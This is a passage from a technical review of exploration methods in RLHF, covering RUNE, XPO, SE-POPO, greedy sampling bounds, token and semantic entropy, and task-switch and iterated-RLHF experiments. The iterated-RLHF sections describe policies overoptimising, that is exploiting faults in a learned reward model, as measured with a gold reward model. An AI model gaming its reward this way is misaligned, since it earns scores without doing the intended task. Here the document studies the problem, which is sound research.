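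Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot-arm tasks. Instead of a human rater, they used a program that compared clips by their true reward. For most tasks they added RUNE to PEBBLE, a preference-learning method built on SAC. This is a demanding test of whether directed exploration helps, because SAC already rewards entropy and PEBBLE already selected clips for comparison when its reward networks gave different predictions. RUNE changes the robot's behaviour so that it produces more of these clips. The table shows average success rates over five runs for some of the tasks.

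| Task | Comparisons | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Button Press (with PPO) | 10,000 | 35% | 51% |

RUNE raised the success rate in 12 of the 14 combinations of task and comparison budget and tied at 100% in the other two. The individual gaps are less reliable. The 80% figures for Sweep Into and Door Close have standard deviations of 40 points, which is what one complete failure in five runs would produce, so a single run may account for the whole difference. Liang and colleagues also tried several decay rates for the bonus and reported the best.

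PEBBLE learned faster with each of three bonuses that reward unfamiliar situations, whether or not the raters' preferences are in doubt there, but it learned fastest with RUNE. On the Door Open task, RUNE's reward networks also ended up closer to the true reward, which is direct evidence that exploration can improve the reward model as well as the policy.

Whenever PEBBLE retrains the reward networks, it rescores all its stored experience, and RUNE recalculates the disagreement too, so the policy never trains on outdated scores after the reward changes. The decay schedule is less suited to a changing reward, because it shrinks the weight on the bonus however much the networks disagree. At ρ = 0.0001, the weight halves about every 6,900 steps. If developers replace the task late in training, disagreement may rise again when the weight is close to zero. A constant weight might be safer in that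 case, since disagreement already falls on its own as comparisons accumulate.

### Optimism without a set of reward models

Training several large reward models is expensive. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proposed a method, XPO, that needs none. It extends online DPO, in which the current policy generates answers, raters compare them, and the policy trains directly on the comparisons. In each round, XPO draws one answer from the current policy and another, y′, from the reference model. After the rater's choice, it looks for the policy that minimises

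α · Σ log π(y′) − Σ log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer in a pair and y⁻ the rejected one. The second sum is DPO's usual loss. The first is new, and it lowers the probability of answers that the reference model produced. (Here α sets the strength of this effect and is not an entropy coefficient.)

The extra term implements optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting on the most favourable estimate of the reward that the data allow. If the estimate is right, the policy earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the next comparisons correct it. In DPO, the reward that a policy implies for an answer is β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, which represents the policy's expected performance on that prompt. If the implied rewards of the reference model's answers stay the same while their probabilities fall, that constant has to rise,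 so the expected performance is higher than the known answers have delivered.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A almost always and answer B once in a million samples, and every comparison so far has paired A with itself. DPO's loss is then the same for every policy, so minimising it does not make B more likely. XPO adds a term that favours policies that give A less often. This makes B more likely, so B is soon compared with A. If B keeps losing, DPO's loss increasingly outweighs the added term. An entropy bonus would also make B more common, but it would keep rewarding B at the same rate however many comparisons B had lost.

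Xie and colleagues proved that after T comparisons, the best of XPO's policies falls short of the best possible regularised objective by no more than about

(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C · log|Π| / T),

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. R_max is the range of the rewards, V_max limits how far policies can depart from the reference model, and |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. C, the coverability, measures how many different answers those policies could concentrate on. With two answers it is at most 2, even if the reference model almost never gives one of them. In the 20-choice task it is at most 21, because an attempt can end in only 21 ways. If mistakes showed only after all 20 choices, it would be 2²⁰ with every policy allowed, and the guarantee would be no better than random choice. XPO needs the same condition as any directed method, that trying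 one text is informative about others.

In preliminary experiments by Xie and colleagues, XPO used much less preference data to match versions of DPO that lacked this kind of optimism. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing body of work that adds optimism to DPO in similar ways.

### Comparisons that are too one-sided

Because XPO's bound contains the factor exp(2R_max), the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows as exp(4R_max). The value of exp(4R_max) is about 55 for a reward range of 1 and about 163,000 for a range of 3, where the best answer beats the worst 95% of the time. Xie and colleagues considered such growth intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

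*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to which answers are compared. Suppose two good answers score 8 and 9 and a typical answer from the reference model scores 0. The good answers beat it 99.97% and 99.99% of the time, so raters would need thousands of comparisons to tell which is better. If they compare the two good answers directly, the better one wins 73% of the time. XPO always takes one answer from the reference model, so its comparisons become less informative as the policy improves.

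Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, changes the exploration bonus to depend on the predicted probability of beating an opponent, which cannot exceed 1 however wide the reward range is. It also uses an earlier version of the policy as the opponent and periodically replaces it with a newer one. The researchers proved that if an answer scores no more than 1 above the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20 · R_max times its shortfall in win probability. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows as a power of R_max instead of exponentially. They also report that SE-POPO needed fewer samples in experiments than methods with and without deliberate exploration.

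However, Xie and colleagues warn that if both answers come from the current policy, training can fail to explore when β is small, even if the reference model covers the good answers. They therefore draw one answer from the reference model. Instead drawing that answer from a model that lags behind the policy is a compromise between the two risks.

### Whether the KL penalty makes deliberate exploration unnecessary

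Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, argue that RLHF can do without optimism. "Greedy" sampling here still produces random answers. After each comparison, the algorithm refits the reward model and adopts the best policy for it under the KL penalty, making no allowance for uncertainty. It then draws the next pair from this policy and the reference model. Wu and colleagues proved that the total regret after T rounds grows only as log T, compared with √T for the best general guarantee without a KL penalty. (This is regret against one fixed best policy, unlike the dynamic regret of the earlier theorems.)

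The proof relies on the fact that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) changes each answer's probability by at most a factor of exp(1/β) relative to the reference model. Every answer that the reference model gives can therefore still be sampled, but the regret bound includes the same exponential factor. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives this factor more generally as exponential in the reward range divided by β.

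Xie and colleagues, by contrast, had proved that online DPO without optimism can fail. For a problem with two possible answers and any β below about 0.087, they constructed a reference model that gives the better answer so rarely that training may never sample it. With a probability that doesn't shrink as β falls, every policy in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 short of the optimum. The table compares the two results.

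| β | Factor in the greedy guarantee, exp(1/β) | Rounds for which online DPO can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | Not covered |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | Not covered |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 6 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | 259 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 134,000 |

The theorems are consistent, since both allow the disadvantage of going without optimism to grow exponentially in 1/β. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations at β = 1 with six possible actions, and greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than optimism. RLHF usually uses a β between 0.01 and 0.1, where the exponential factor makes Wu and colleagues' guarantee almost uninformative. Greedy sampling may still work well there, because the guarantee is only an upper bound on regret. Xie and colleagues' result is also a worst case, for a reference model chosen to make the problem hard.

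The choice of target matters as much as β. Suppose an excellent answer has a reward of 1, every other answer has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives the excellent one once in a million samples. At β = 0.1, the optimal regularised policy gives it only about 2% of the time. A policy that never finds it falls only 0.002 short of the optimum on the regularised objective, although it misses almost all the reward that an unrestricted policy could earn. At β = 0.05, the shortfall is 0.31. Low regret under a strong KL penalty can therefore mean that the target requires little exploration, rather than that the policy explores well. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, likewise warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may do worse on ordinary regret.

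Ji and colleagues also show how much optimism can reduce regret. Their algorithm adds a bonus to each answer's average observed reward, proportional to 1/√N for an answer it has tried N times, and then applies the KL formula. With K answers and T rounds, its regret grows roughly as K · log²T/β, which is linear in 1/β. Once β falls below √(K/T), which is 0.1 for ten answers and 1,000 rounds, the penalty hardly matters and the bound becomes the familiar √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. They proved nearly matching lower bounds, so no algorithm could do much better. But their algorithm observes rewards directly instead of comparisons, and it learns about each answer separately, which is impossible for a language model.

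*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) defends greedy methods using a different standard of success, which considers only whether the reward model ranks the right answer first. By this standard, the total regret of greedy training stays bounded however long it runs. The proof assumes that the best answer leads every alternative by a fixed margin and that the reference model can produce it. This standard evaluates the reward model and not the policy. A reward model could rank first an answer that the policy gives once in a million samples, and a developer would still have to find that answer to benefit from it.

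All these theorems assume that what people prefer stays fixed and that the class of reward models or policies can represent it. The estimated reward still changes with each new comparison, so the theorems cover the mildest kind of shifting reward. They also assume that the policy moves straight to the new optimum after each update, which leaves out the delays caused by rare samples, weak gradients and clipping.

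*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows what can go wrong as training moves the policy toward the optimum. It analyses REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, with exact gradients and a separate weight for each answer. To get within ε of the best reward, the KL coefficient β has to be about as small as ε. With a penalty that weak, the probability of the best answers can collapse during training, and the penalty pulls it back strongly only after it has fallen exponentially. Training can therefore take time exponential in 1/√ε, even when the base model gives the best answers reasonably often. The limit of exp(1/β) that protects greedy sampling describes the optimum for each reward model, which gradient training may take a very long time to reach.

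### Whether token entropy measures exploration

Much of the research on language models measures exploration by token entropy. Cheng, Huang and colleagues give some support for this in *Reasoning with Exploration*. Entropy in Qwen2.5's mathematical answers was higher at words that connect steps of an argument, as it was in Qwen3-8B, and in sentences where the model checked its own work. To find behaviour that was rare before training, they also measured how much each sentence in the trained model's answers differed in meaning from the base model's sentences. The 10% that differed most had higher entropy than the rest. These correlations show that the model is more uncertain when it does something unusual, but not that more randomness would produce more unusual reasoning.

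Cheng and colleagues' own method adds a term to each token's advantage that grows with the entropy at that position, up to half the size of the original advantage. When most answers in a group are correct, each correct token has an advantage of about 0.45, and the method raises this to about 0.67 at an uncertain position. This doesn't reward randomness. Reinforcing the chosen word at an uncertain position tends to make the policy more certain there, and Cheng and colleagues report that this happened. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B solved problems on one attempt and on at least one of k attempts (pass@k).

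| Test | k | Base model: one / k attempts | GRPO: one / k attempts | GRPO with the entropy term: one / k attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 5.2% / 66.7% | 11.9% / 46.7% | 12.6% / 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 2.2% / 50.0% | 10.7% / 50.0% | 11.8% / 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 128 | 28.3% / 90.4% | 55.6% / 91.6% | 57.8% / 91.6% |
| MATH500 | 16 | 54.4% / 88.8% | 55.3% / 65.4% | 58.5% / 74.0% |

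On AIME 2024 and MATH500, GRPO raised the model's score with a single attempt but lowered it with many attempts. The entropy term recovered part of that drop. GRPO doesn't always lower the many-attempt score. On AIME 2024, it raised the 256-attempt score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, from 70.0% to 83.3%.

Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to minimise its entropy can also raise accuracy. This can be consistent with the case for exploration. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time on seven problems out of ten, and 20% of the time on the other three. The right answer is the model's most common answer on the seven, but some wrong answer is more common on the three. Minimising entropy until only the most common answer remains raises single-attempt accuracy from 34% to 70%, but lowers the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts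 from 99% to 70%. The model more reliably gives the right answers it already favoured, but stops producing the right answer to the other three problems. Cui and colleagues' curve, on which accuracy rises as entropy falls, also describes single attempts.

When the reward changes, the probability of success in k attempts is more relevant than token entropy. If a fraction p of the policy's answers would score well under the new reward, a batch of k answers contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and training can reinforce such an answer only after the policy has sampled one. Developers who retrain a reward model can estimate p by using the new model to score samples from the current policy. Tests against fixed solutions measure success only under the old reward.

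Guessing can also raise the rate of success in k attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a policy that guesses at random would solve 23% of the problems with 256 attempts at each. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B solved 16.7% and 20.0% on the two AIME sets, which is no better than guessing, so we can't infer anything about its reasoning from those scores.

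Another alternative is semantic entropy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calculates it by sampling several answers to a problem, grouping those with the same final result, and taking the entropy over the groups. Sixteen differently worded solutions that all reach the same number have a semantic entropy of zero, however high their token entropy. The measure ignores differences in wording, but it also ignores differences in method, which could matter in RLHF because a new reward model might prefer one method for its clarity. The paper uses semantic entropy to order training problems from easy to hard, so its experiments don't test whether the measure predicts how well a policy adapts to a new reward.

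### When the reward models share an error

Exploration directed by disagreement between reward models has its own weakness, because it misses the errors that the models share. RUNE's networks trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their starting weights and the batches they saw. If the comparisons favour long answers, all the networks may learn to overrate length, and their disagreement will be close to zero.

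If every reward model overrates an answer, the policy produces it often, so raters will see it and can correct the error, unless they share it. But if every model underrates an answer, the policy stops producing it and the error can persist. Suppose raters would love an answer that all three models score 0.1, while the alternative scores 0.5. Because the models agree, the answer gets no disagreement bonus. An entropy bonus doesn't depend on the models' agreement, and with α = 0.2 the policy would still give this answer about 12% of the time, so raters would soon compare it with the alternative.

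Disagreement can also be high where there is nothing useful to learn. Three reward models not trained on gibberish may score a piece of it −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which gives a standard deviation of 0.82 and a larger bonus than the disputed answer received. Raters can settle one such case, but there are endless others. A KL penalty helps if it is strong enough. Suppose gibberish has a total probability of one in a million under the reference model, all of it produces this much disagreement, and the policy receives the full standard deviation as a bonus. If sensible answers also average 0.5 but cause no disagreement, gibberish makes up about 0.35% of the optimal policy's answers with a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, and 93% with β = 0.05.

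Liang and colleagues' simulated rater never made a mistake, so their experiments can't show how serious shared errors are in practice. RUNE learned about equally fast with three, five or seven networks. Three may be enough, or further networks trained in the same way may add little independent information. XPO doesn't rely on agreement among a few networks, but its guarantee assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the best regularised policy. Consistent mistakes by raters would also bias what it learns.

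A small amount of undirected exploration is therefore worth keeping alongside a directed bonus. Developers could send raters some answers chosen regardless of whether the models disagree about them, including answers the models agree are mediocre. They could use an entropy bonus with a KL penalty to keep such answers available.

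## What experiments show when the reward changes during training

Keeping unusual answers available is worth the drawbacks only if it helps a policy adapt when the reward changes. Most of the experiments described so far kept the reward fixed, so they couldn't test this. A smaller group of studies did change it. Some refitted a reward model while a simulated robot trained on its scores, one repeated the whole RLHF process for four rounds, and two moved a language model from one task to another. Some policies in each kind of study adapted badly. Low entropy is one possible cause, but outdated scores, damage from an earlier faulty reward and changes in the network can produce much the same result.

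### Robots that learn from stored experience

TRPO and PPO train on the policy's latest behaviour and then discard it, so the rewards they use always come from a recent version of the reward model. This suits a changing reward but requires a lot of new experience. Soft actor-critic (SAC) needs much less, because it stores every step and its reward in a replay buffer and trains on them many times. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) adapted SAC to learning from preferences. Liang and colleagues later added to PEBBLE their bonus for disagreement between reward models.

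The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 examples of some action. The old reward model gave 9,000 of them a score of 1, and the new one gave the latest 1,000 a score of 0. SAC's critic learns the average, 0.9, so the policy keeps choosing the action even though its reward is now 0. Trying the action more often corrects this slowly, because the old scores stay in the buffer. The robot would need another 80,000 examples to bring the average down to 0.1.

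PEBBLE instead rescores the entire buffer each time it refits the reward model. Lee and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, using 1,400 comparisons from a program with access to the true reward and ten runs per setting. Rescoring clearly improved performance, which they attributed to the robot being more robust to changes in its reward model.

A robot with outdated scores may learn the wrong value for the right behaviour despite having plenty of data on it, but even accurate scores can't help a robot that has explored too little to have any good behaviour in its data. As with stored answers in RLHF, rescoring can bring back behaviour that the robot gave up, but can't supply behaviour it has never tried. A narrow policy with a long memory may therefore adapt faster than an equally narrow one trained with PPO.

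PEBBLE also widens the robot's behaviour before the first comparison. For 10,000 steps, the robot trains only on a reward for reaching situations unlike those already in the buffer, measured by the distance to a near neighbour. This encourages entropy in the situations the robot visits, whereas an entropy bonus encourages it in the actions. A robot that moves randomly on the spot has high action entropy but gives the rater very little to judge. Pre-training improved PEBBLE further on the four-legged robot. It also helped a version of the 2017 method rebuilt with PPO on two of three walking and running tasks.

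Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, compared PEBBLE and this PPO version more systematically. They used two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting and six kinds of simulated rater, including one that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. In the largest walking experiments, the rater made 2,000 comparisons in ten sessions, so the reward changed ten times during a run. The B-Pref appendix describes PPO as more robust than SAC to such changes, because SAC reuses old experience. That is a reasonable description of SAC without rescoring, but Lee and colleagues did not run the comparison that would isolate the effect of reusing old experience. In their benchmark, PEBBLE, which is SAC with rescoring, did better than PPO in most settings and much better on the robot-arm tasks.

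These results can't settle the 2017 claim about entropy either. SAC, which rewards entropy by design, did better under a changing reward than PPO, which was run with an entropy bonus of zero. But the methods also differ in how they reuse data and estimate future rewards, and either difference could explain the result. Lee and colleagues write that they tuned all settings separately for each task. If that included the bonus, zero was the best value they tried for PPO, which would be weak evidence against the 2017 claim. But zero may just have been the default.

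The experiments also varied when the reward model received its comparisons. One schedule doubled the size of the first sessions and shrank the later ones, and another did the opposite. On most tasks, neither schedule gave results much different from those with equal sessions. For PEBBLE at least, it seems to matter little whether the reward model gets most of its evidence early or late.

### Four rounds of RLHF with a simulated rater

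Developers of language models often change the reward between rounds of training. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), Bai and colleagues were the first to iterate RLHF in this way, in 2022. They found that their reward model was unreliable for high-scoring answers because it had been trained on too few of them, so they collected new comparisons of answers from the improved policy. In each round they restarted the policy from the supervised model, a language model fine-tuned on example answers before any reinforcement learning.

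Wolf and colleagues tested whether that restart matters. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. A reward model with seven billion parameters, which they call the gold reward model, replaced the human rater. They used its score as the measure of true quality, so they could measure overoptimisation directly.

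Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

- The current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one.
- A new reward model, always starting from the same weights, learned from these choices and, in some versions, from those of earlier rounds.
- PPO trained the policy on the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

Every 300 steps, both reward models scored the policy's answers to 2,000 instructions that it had not trained on. Nearly all settings had eight runs.

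The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.0001, a hundredth of the bottom of the usual range, so a policy 200 nats from its reference model lost only 0.02 in reward. With so little constraint, the first-round policy exploited the reward model's faults, and its gold score fell below zero at divergences beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold score even that far out, because the reward models had been trained on the kind of answers that the first one scored too highly. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

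The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. By the fourth round this meant 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so the advantage may come from the amount of data as much as from its variety. Sampling 1,000 comparisons across all rounds, or using only those from the latest round, was better than a single round of RLHF but worse than using everything. Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the reward models from different rounds, but found no clear gain with small reward models. With larger ones, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling all the comparisons.

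Each new reward model corrected errors in the previous one, and a policy that could adapt to it produced better answers. This is evidence that repeated changes to the reward can improve the policy.

### Where each round starts

Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each new round: the supervised model, the policy from the end of the previous round, and a mixture. The mixture interpolates between the weights w of two networks,

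w_start(k) = (1 − η) · w_start(k − 1) + η · w_end(k − 1),

where k is the round and η lies between 0 and 1. Setting η = 0 always restarts from the supervised model, and η = 1 continues from the last policy.

Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable approach, even though it discarded everything the policy had learned. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Zero has no natural meaning for these scores, so the comparison with restarted policies is more informative. When Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy and sampled the comparisons in the same way, the gold score improved in every round. Restarting required no extra computation because every round had 6,000 steps regardless of the starting point.

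Mixing improved steadily on average but didn't rescue the runs that had overoptimised badly. The formula suggests a reason. If training changes the weights by Δ in a round, the next round starts η · Δ away from where the previous one did, so the starting point for round k is

w_start(k) = w_supervised + η · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ₋₁).

With η = 0.5, half of every earlier change remains in the starting weights. Mixing therefore weakens the effect of a bad round but doesn't remove it, unless later training moves the weights back. Mixing worked considerably better with the larger reward models, probably in part because training on them did less harm to the policy in the first place.

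Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of the continued policies to a loss of entropy caused by prolonged optimisation. This is plausible, because by the end of the fourth round a continued policy had trained for 24,000 steps and a restarted one for 6,000, and the PPO settings they list do not include an entropy bonus. But they report no measurements of entropy, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

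A simpler explanation is that the continued policies had overoptimised in the first round, so many of their answers were already bad when the second began. Bad policies aren't necessarily narrow. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments with an entropy bonus, entropy rose in the overoptimised runs and fell in the stable ones. A policy that writes many kinds of nonsense also has trouble finding a good answer when the reward model improves, and more randomness wouldn't help it.

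The comparison data may have made things worse, because a continued policy's answers become the next round's comparisons. If both answers to an instruction are poor, the reward model learns which kind of poor answer is better but little about what a good answer looks like. Restarted policies face this problem too, since the previous round's final policy writes the answers being compared. But they produce sensible text at the start of training, so they can benefit from what the reward model learned about such text in earlier rounds.

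The models were also very small by current standards, and a simulated rater is more consistent than people. The KL penalty may matter even more, because at the usual strength the first round would probably have done less damage and the choice of starting point might have made less difference.

### Moving a language model to a new task

Petrenko and colleagues changed the reward more abruptly, by replacing the task. They trained Qwen3-8B on either AIME-style mathematics or AppWorld's simulated apps, then trained the best checkpoint on the other task. They did this with GRPO, DAPO (whose clipping lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise faster) and REPO-R (which holds entropy near a target). Each curve is an average over three runs.

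Policies trained with GRPO did poorly in the second stage, in both directions. Those trained with DAPO, and especially REPO-R, started that stage with high entropy and kept exploring. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that GRPO's policies could no longer explore because their entropy had collapsed.

Their results for each task alone help in judging this conclusion. The table shows success rates in per cent and the change in entropy from the original model to the best checkpoint.

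| Method | AIME 2024 / 2025 | Entropy change, AIME | AppWorld normal / challenge | Entropy change, AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45 / 32 | −47% | 46 / 21 | −64% |
| DAPO | 43 / 32 | +158% | 51 / 28 | +40% |
| REPO-R | 45 / 34 | +91% | 49 / 25 | −9% |

After training on AIME, the three methods had almost the same scores but very different entropy. GRPO's failure on AppWorld therefore can't come from having learned less mathematics, which supports the entropy explanation. It also means that a method's score on the first task doesn't predict whether it will have trouble on the second.

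In the AppWorld columns, GRPO scored 3 to 7 points below the other two methods even when training started from the original model, with no mathematics stage. This weakens the case that the first stage caused GRPO's deficit in the second, because some of that deficit would have appeared whatever state the first stage had left the policy in. Petrenko and colleagues present the second stage as learning curves without a table of final scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the deficit the first stage added. A crossed design would have answered this by training the first-stage checkpoints from all three methods on the second task with the same method.

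AppWorld illustrates how low entropy could do harm even when the average score is unchanged. The experiments used groups of about six attempts at each task, and the original Qwen3 models solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in one of the test sets. A varied policy with a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt would have at least one success in about 47% of its groups (1 − 0.9⁶), which the algorithm could reinforce. A collapsed policy that always solved one task in ten and never solved the others would also average 10%, but it would learn nothing because all six attempts at a task would get the same reward. The actual training reward was the fraction of a task's tests that passed, which gives some credit for partial progress and makes the contrast less extreme.

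Switching between AIME and AppWorld changes the task, whereas retraining a reward model changes the scores for answers to the same kind of prompt. In the second stage of these experiments, the policy had to discover good behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, but nothing penalised it for the answers it had learned to give in the first. When a reward model is retrained, the policy has to abandon an answer it has learned to favour. Low entropy should be at least as harmful in that case, because the policy's answers vary least on the prompts where the reward has changed. The experiments don't test this, and both of their rewards came from programs, not from a model of human preferences.

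### A company's test of a higher entropy target

Becker, Philips and Garg (2026), in *Continued Training with Entropy Preserving RL*, ran a similar experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They published it in June as a post by their company, Applied Compute. No outside reviewers checked the result, and they don't report the number of runs. Applied Compute builds custom models for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in showing that it can keep models trainable.

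Becker and colleagues first trained a model for 100 steps on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench, in which it acts as a customer-service agent. They then switched to IFBench, which tests how precisely a model follows instructions. They ran this sequence once with GRPO and once with REPO-R. In a third run, they started from the first-stage REPO-R checkpoint and raised only the entropy target for the second stage.

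| Run | Token entropy in the first stage | Token entropy in the second stage | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 | Rose briefly, then fell to about 0.05 | Rose, then declined to about 0.61 |
| REPO-R | About 0.26 | About 0.26 | Still improving at the end |
| REPO-R with a higher target | Same checkpoint as REPO-R | About 0.30 on average | Ahead of ordinary REPO-R from step 189 |

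GRPO and REPO-R had similar scores on tau2-bench at the end of the first stage, so preserving entropy did not hurt performance there. As in the AIME experiments, the harm from GRPO's loss of entropy appeared only on the next task. GRPO's answers to the same prompt also became more alike and more repetitive by several measures, so its low token entropy reflected a loss of variety in the text.

GRPO's entropy rose briefly at the start of the second stage, probably because the policy had become certain on customer-service conversations and the new prompts were unfamiliar, rather than because it was recovering. Entropy measured on one task's prompts may therefore not predict how narrow a policy will be on another task.

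GRPO's score on IFBench improved at first and declined later, after the policy's entropy had fallen again. This only partly fits the entropy explanation, because a collapsed policy that couldn't explore should have struggled from the first step. The collapse in the second stage may have mattered more than the one in the first. Becker and colleagues don't report a run in which GRPO trained on IFBench from the original model. If the score also rose and then declined in such a run, the failure couldn't be attributed to the customer-service stage.

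The run with the higher entropy target is the best evidence here that entropy itself makes a difference. It used the same starting weights and training method as ordinary REPO-R, and differed only in its target, which was 0.32 nats instead of about 0.27. It led at every evaluation from step 189, by a widening gap, and its tau2-bench score stayed level with ordinary REPO-R's.

Even if the result holds up in repeated runs, higher entropy may not be the cause of the better score. REPO-R raises entropy by reweighting the updates for rare tokens, and this reweighting could improve the score itself, with higher entropy as a by-product. The run also varied entropy after the task had changed. It therefore suggests that more exploration helps while a policy learns a new task, but not that a policy must already have high entropy when it starts.

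### Whether low entropy caused the failures

A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. After long training, some units may respond to no input and others may respond the same way to every input, so further updates change the network's behaviour less than they would in a fresh network. Long training also lowers entropy, so low entropy and loss of plasticity tend to appear together, and either could be the reason a policy adapts slowly.

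Training on examples can show whether a policy learns slowly because it has lost entropy or because of a fault in the network. The collapsed policy from the earlier example gives the good answer with probability p = 0.001, so its policy gradient is only about 0.001. If the developer instead trains it to copy the good answer, the gradient is 1 − p, about 0.999. At a learning rate of 1, copying makes the good answer the more likely one after four updates, while the exact policy gradient takes about 500. A policy that has only lost entropy should therefore learn quickly from examples, and if it learns slowly from them too, the fault is in the network.

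Loss of plasticity may not explain the AIME and AppWorld results. Petrenko and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, so most of the network could not have deteriorated. The additional matrices could still have deteriorated, and a developer could check this by merging them into the model and starting the second stage with new ones.

Rounding can also look like a loss of plasticity. In single precision, a token's probability p can be so close to 1 that 1 − p rounds to zero, and the token's gradient vanishes. Petrenko and colleagues found that this affected 30 to 40% of tokens, many of them fixed formatting or programming syntax. Correcting it made much less difference than their other numerical fixes because those gradients are tiny even when computed correctly. This rounding error is therefore unlikely to explain why a policy fails on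 a new task.

The table shows which explanations each comparison leaves open.

| Comparison | Low entropy at the start | Lost plasticity | Damage from a faulty earlier reward | Difference in training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued or restarted policy in iterated RLHF | Possible, but not measured | Possible | Likely | Ruled out |
| GRPO or REPO-R, between AIME and AppWorld | Possible | Possible, but limited by LoRA | Unlikely | Likely to contribute |
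| GRPO or REPO-R, from tau2-bench to IFBench | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Default or higher entropy target on IFBench | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Only the strength of the reweighting |

A faulty earlier reward is unlikely in the two middle rows because first-stage training had not made GRPO's answers much worse. In that stage, GRPO did about as well as REPO-R on AIME and tau2-bench and was only a few points behind on AppWorld.

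Restarting the policy between rounds works against all of the first three causes. The supervised model still has its original entropy, its weights have not been through thousands of steps of PPO, and it has never trained on a faulty reward. Restarting is therefore a sensible precaution when a developer doesn't know the cause, but its success can't identify which one was responsible. To find out, the developer could try a partial restart, training the supervised model to copy the last policy's answers and match their probabilities. This gives a network with much less training the old policy's entropy and bad habits. If the new network adapts well in the next round, lost plasticity was the problem, but if it fails as the old policy did, the problem lies in the answers the policy gives.

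Measuring the policy's answers at the start of a round would show whether they are too similar or whether the policy has learned to give bad ones. If the sampled answers are nearly identical, more entropy might help. If they are varied but the gold model scores nearly all of them poorly, an entropy bonus would mostly produce more bad answers, and restarting or strengthening the KL penalty would work better.

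None of these experiments varies only the entropy bonus while a reward model is being retrained, the situation the 2017 remark was about. Such a test would not need much compute at the scale Wolf and colleagues used. Their four rounds took about 35 hours per run on one A100 graphics card, plus 18 hours for the gold model to score the results, so eight runs with a bonus and eight without would take about 850 hours. Both groups should start each round from the previous round's policy, since a restart would hide the effect. Both should also have a KL penalty of normal strength, so that the first round doesn't ruin the policy before the bonus can have an effect.
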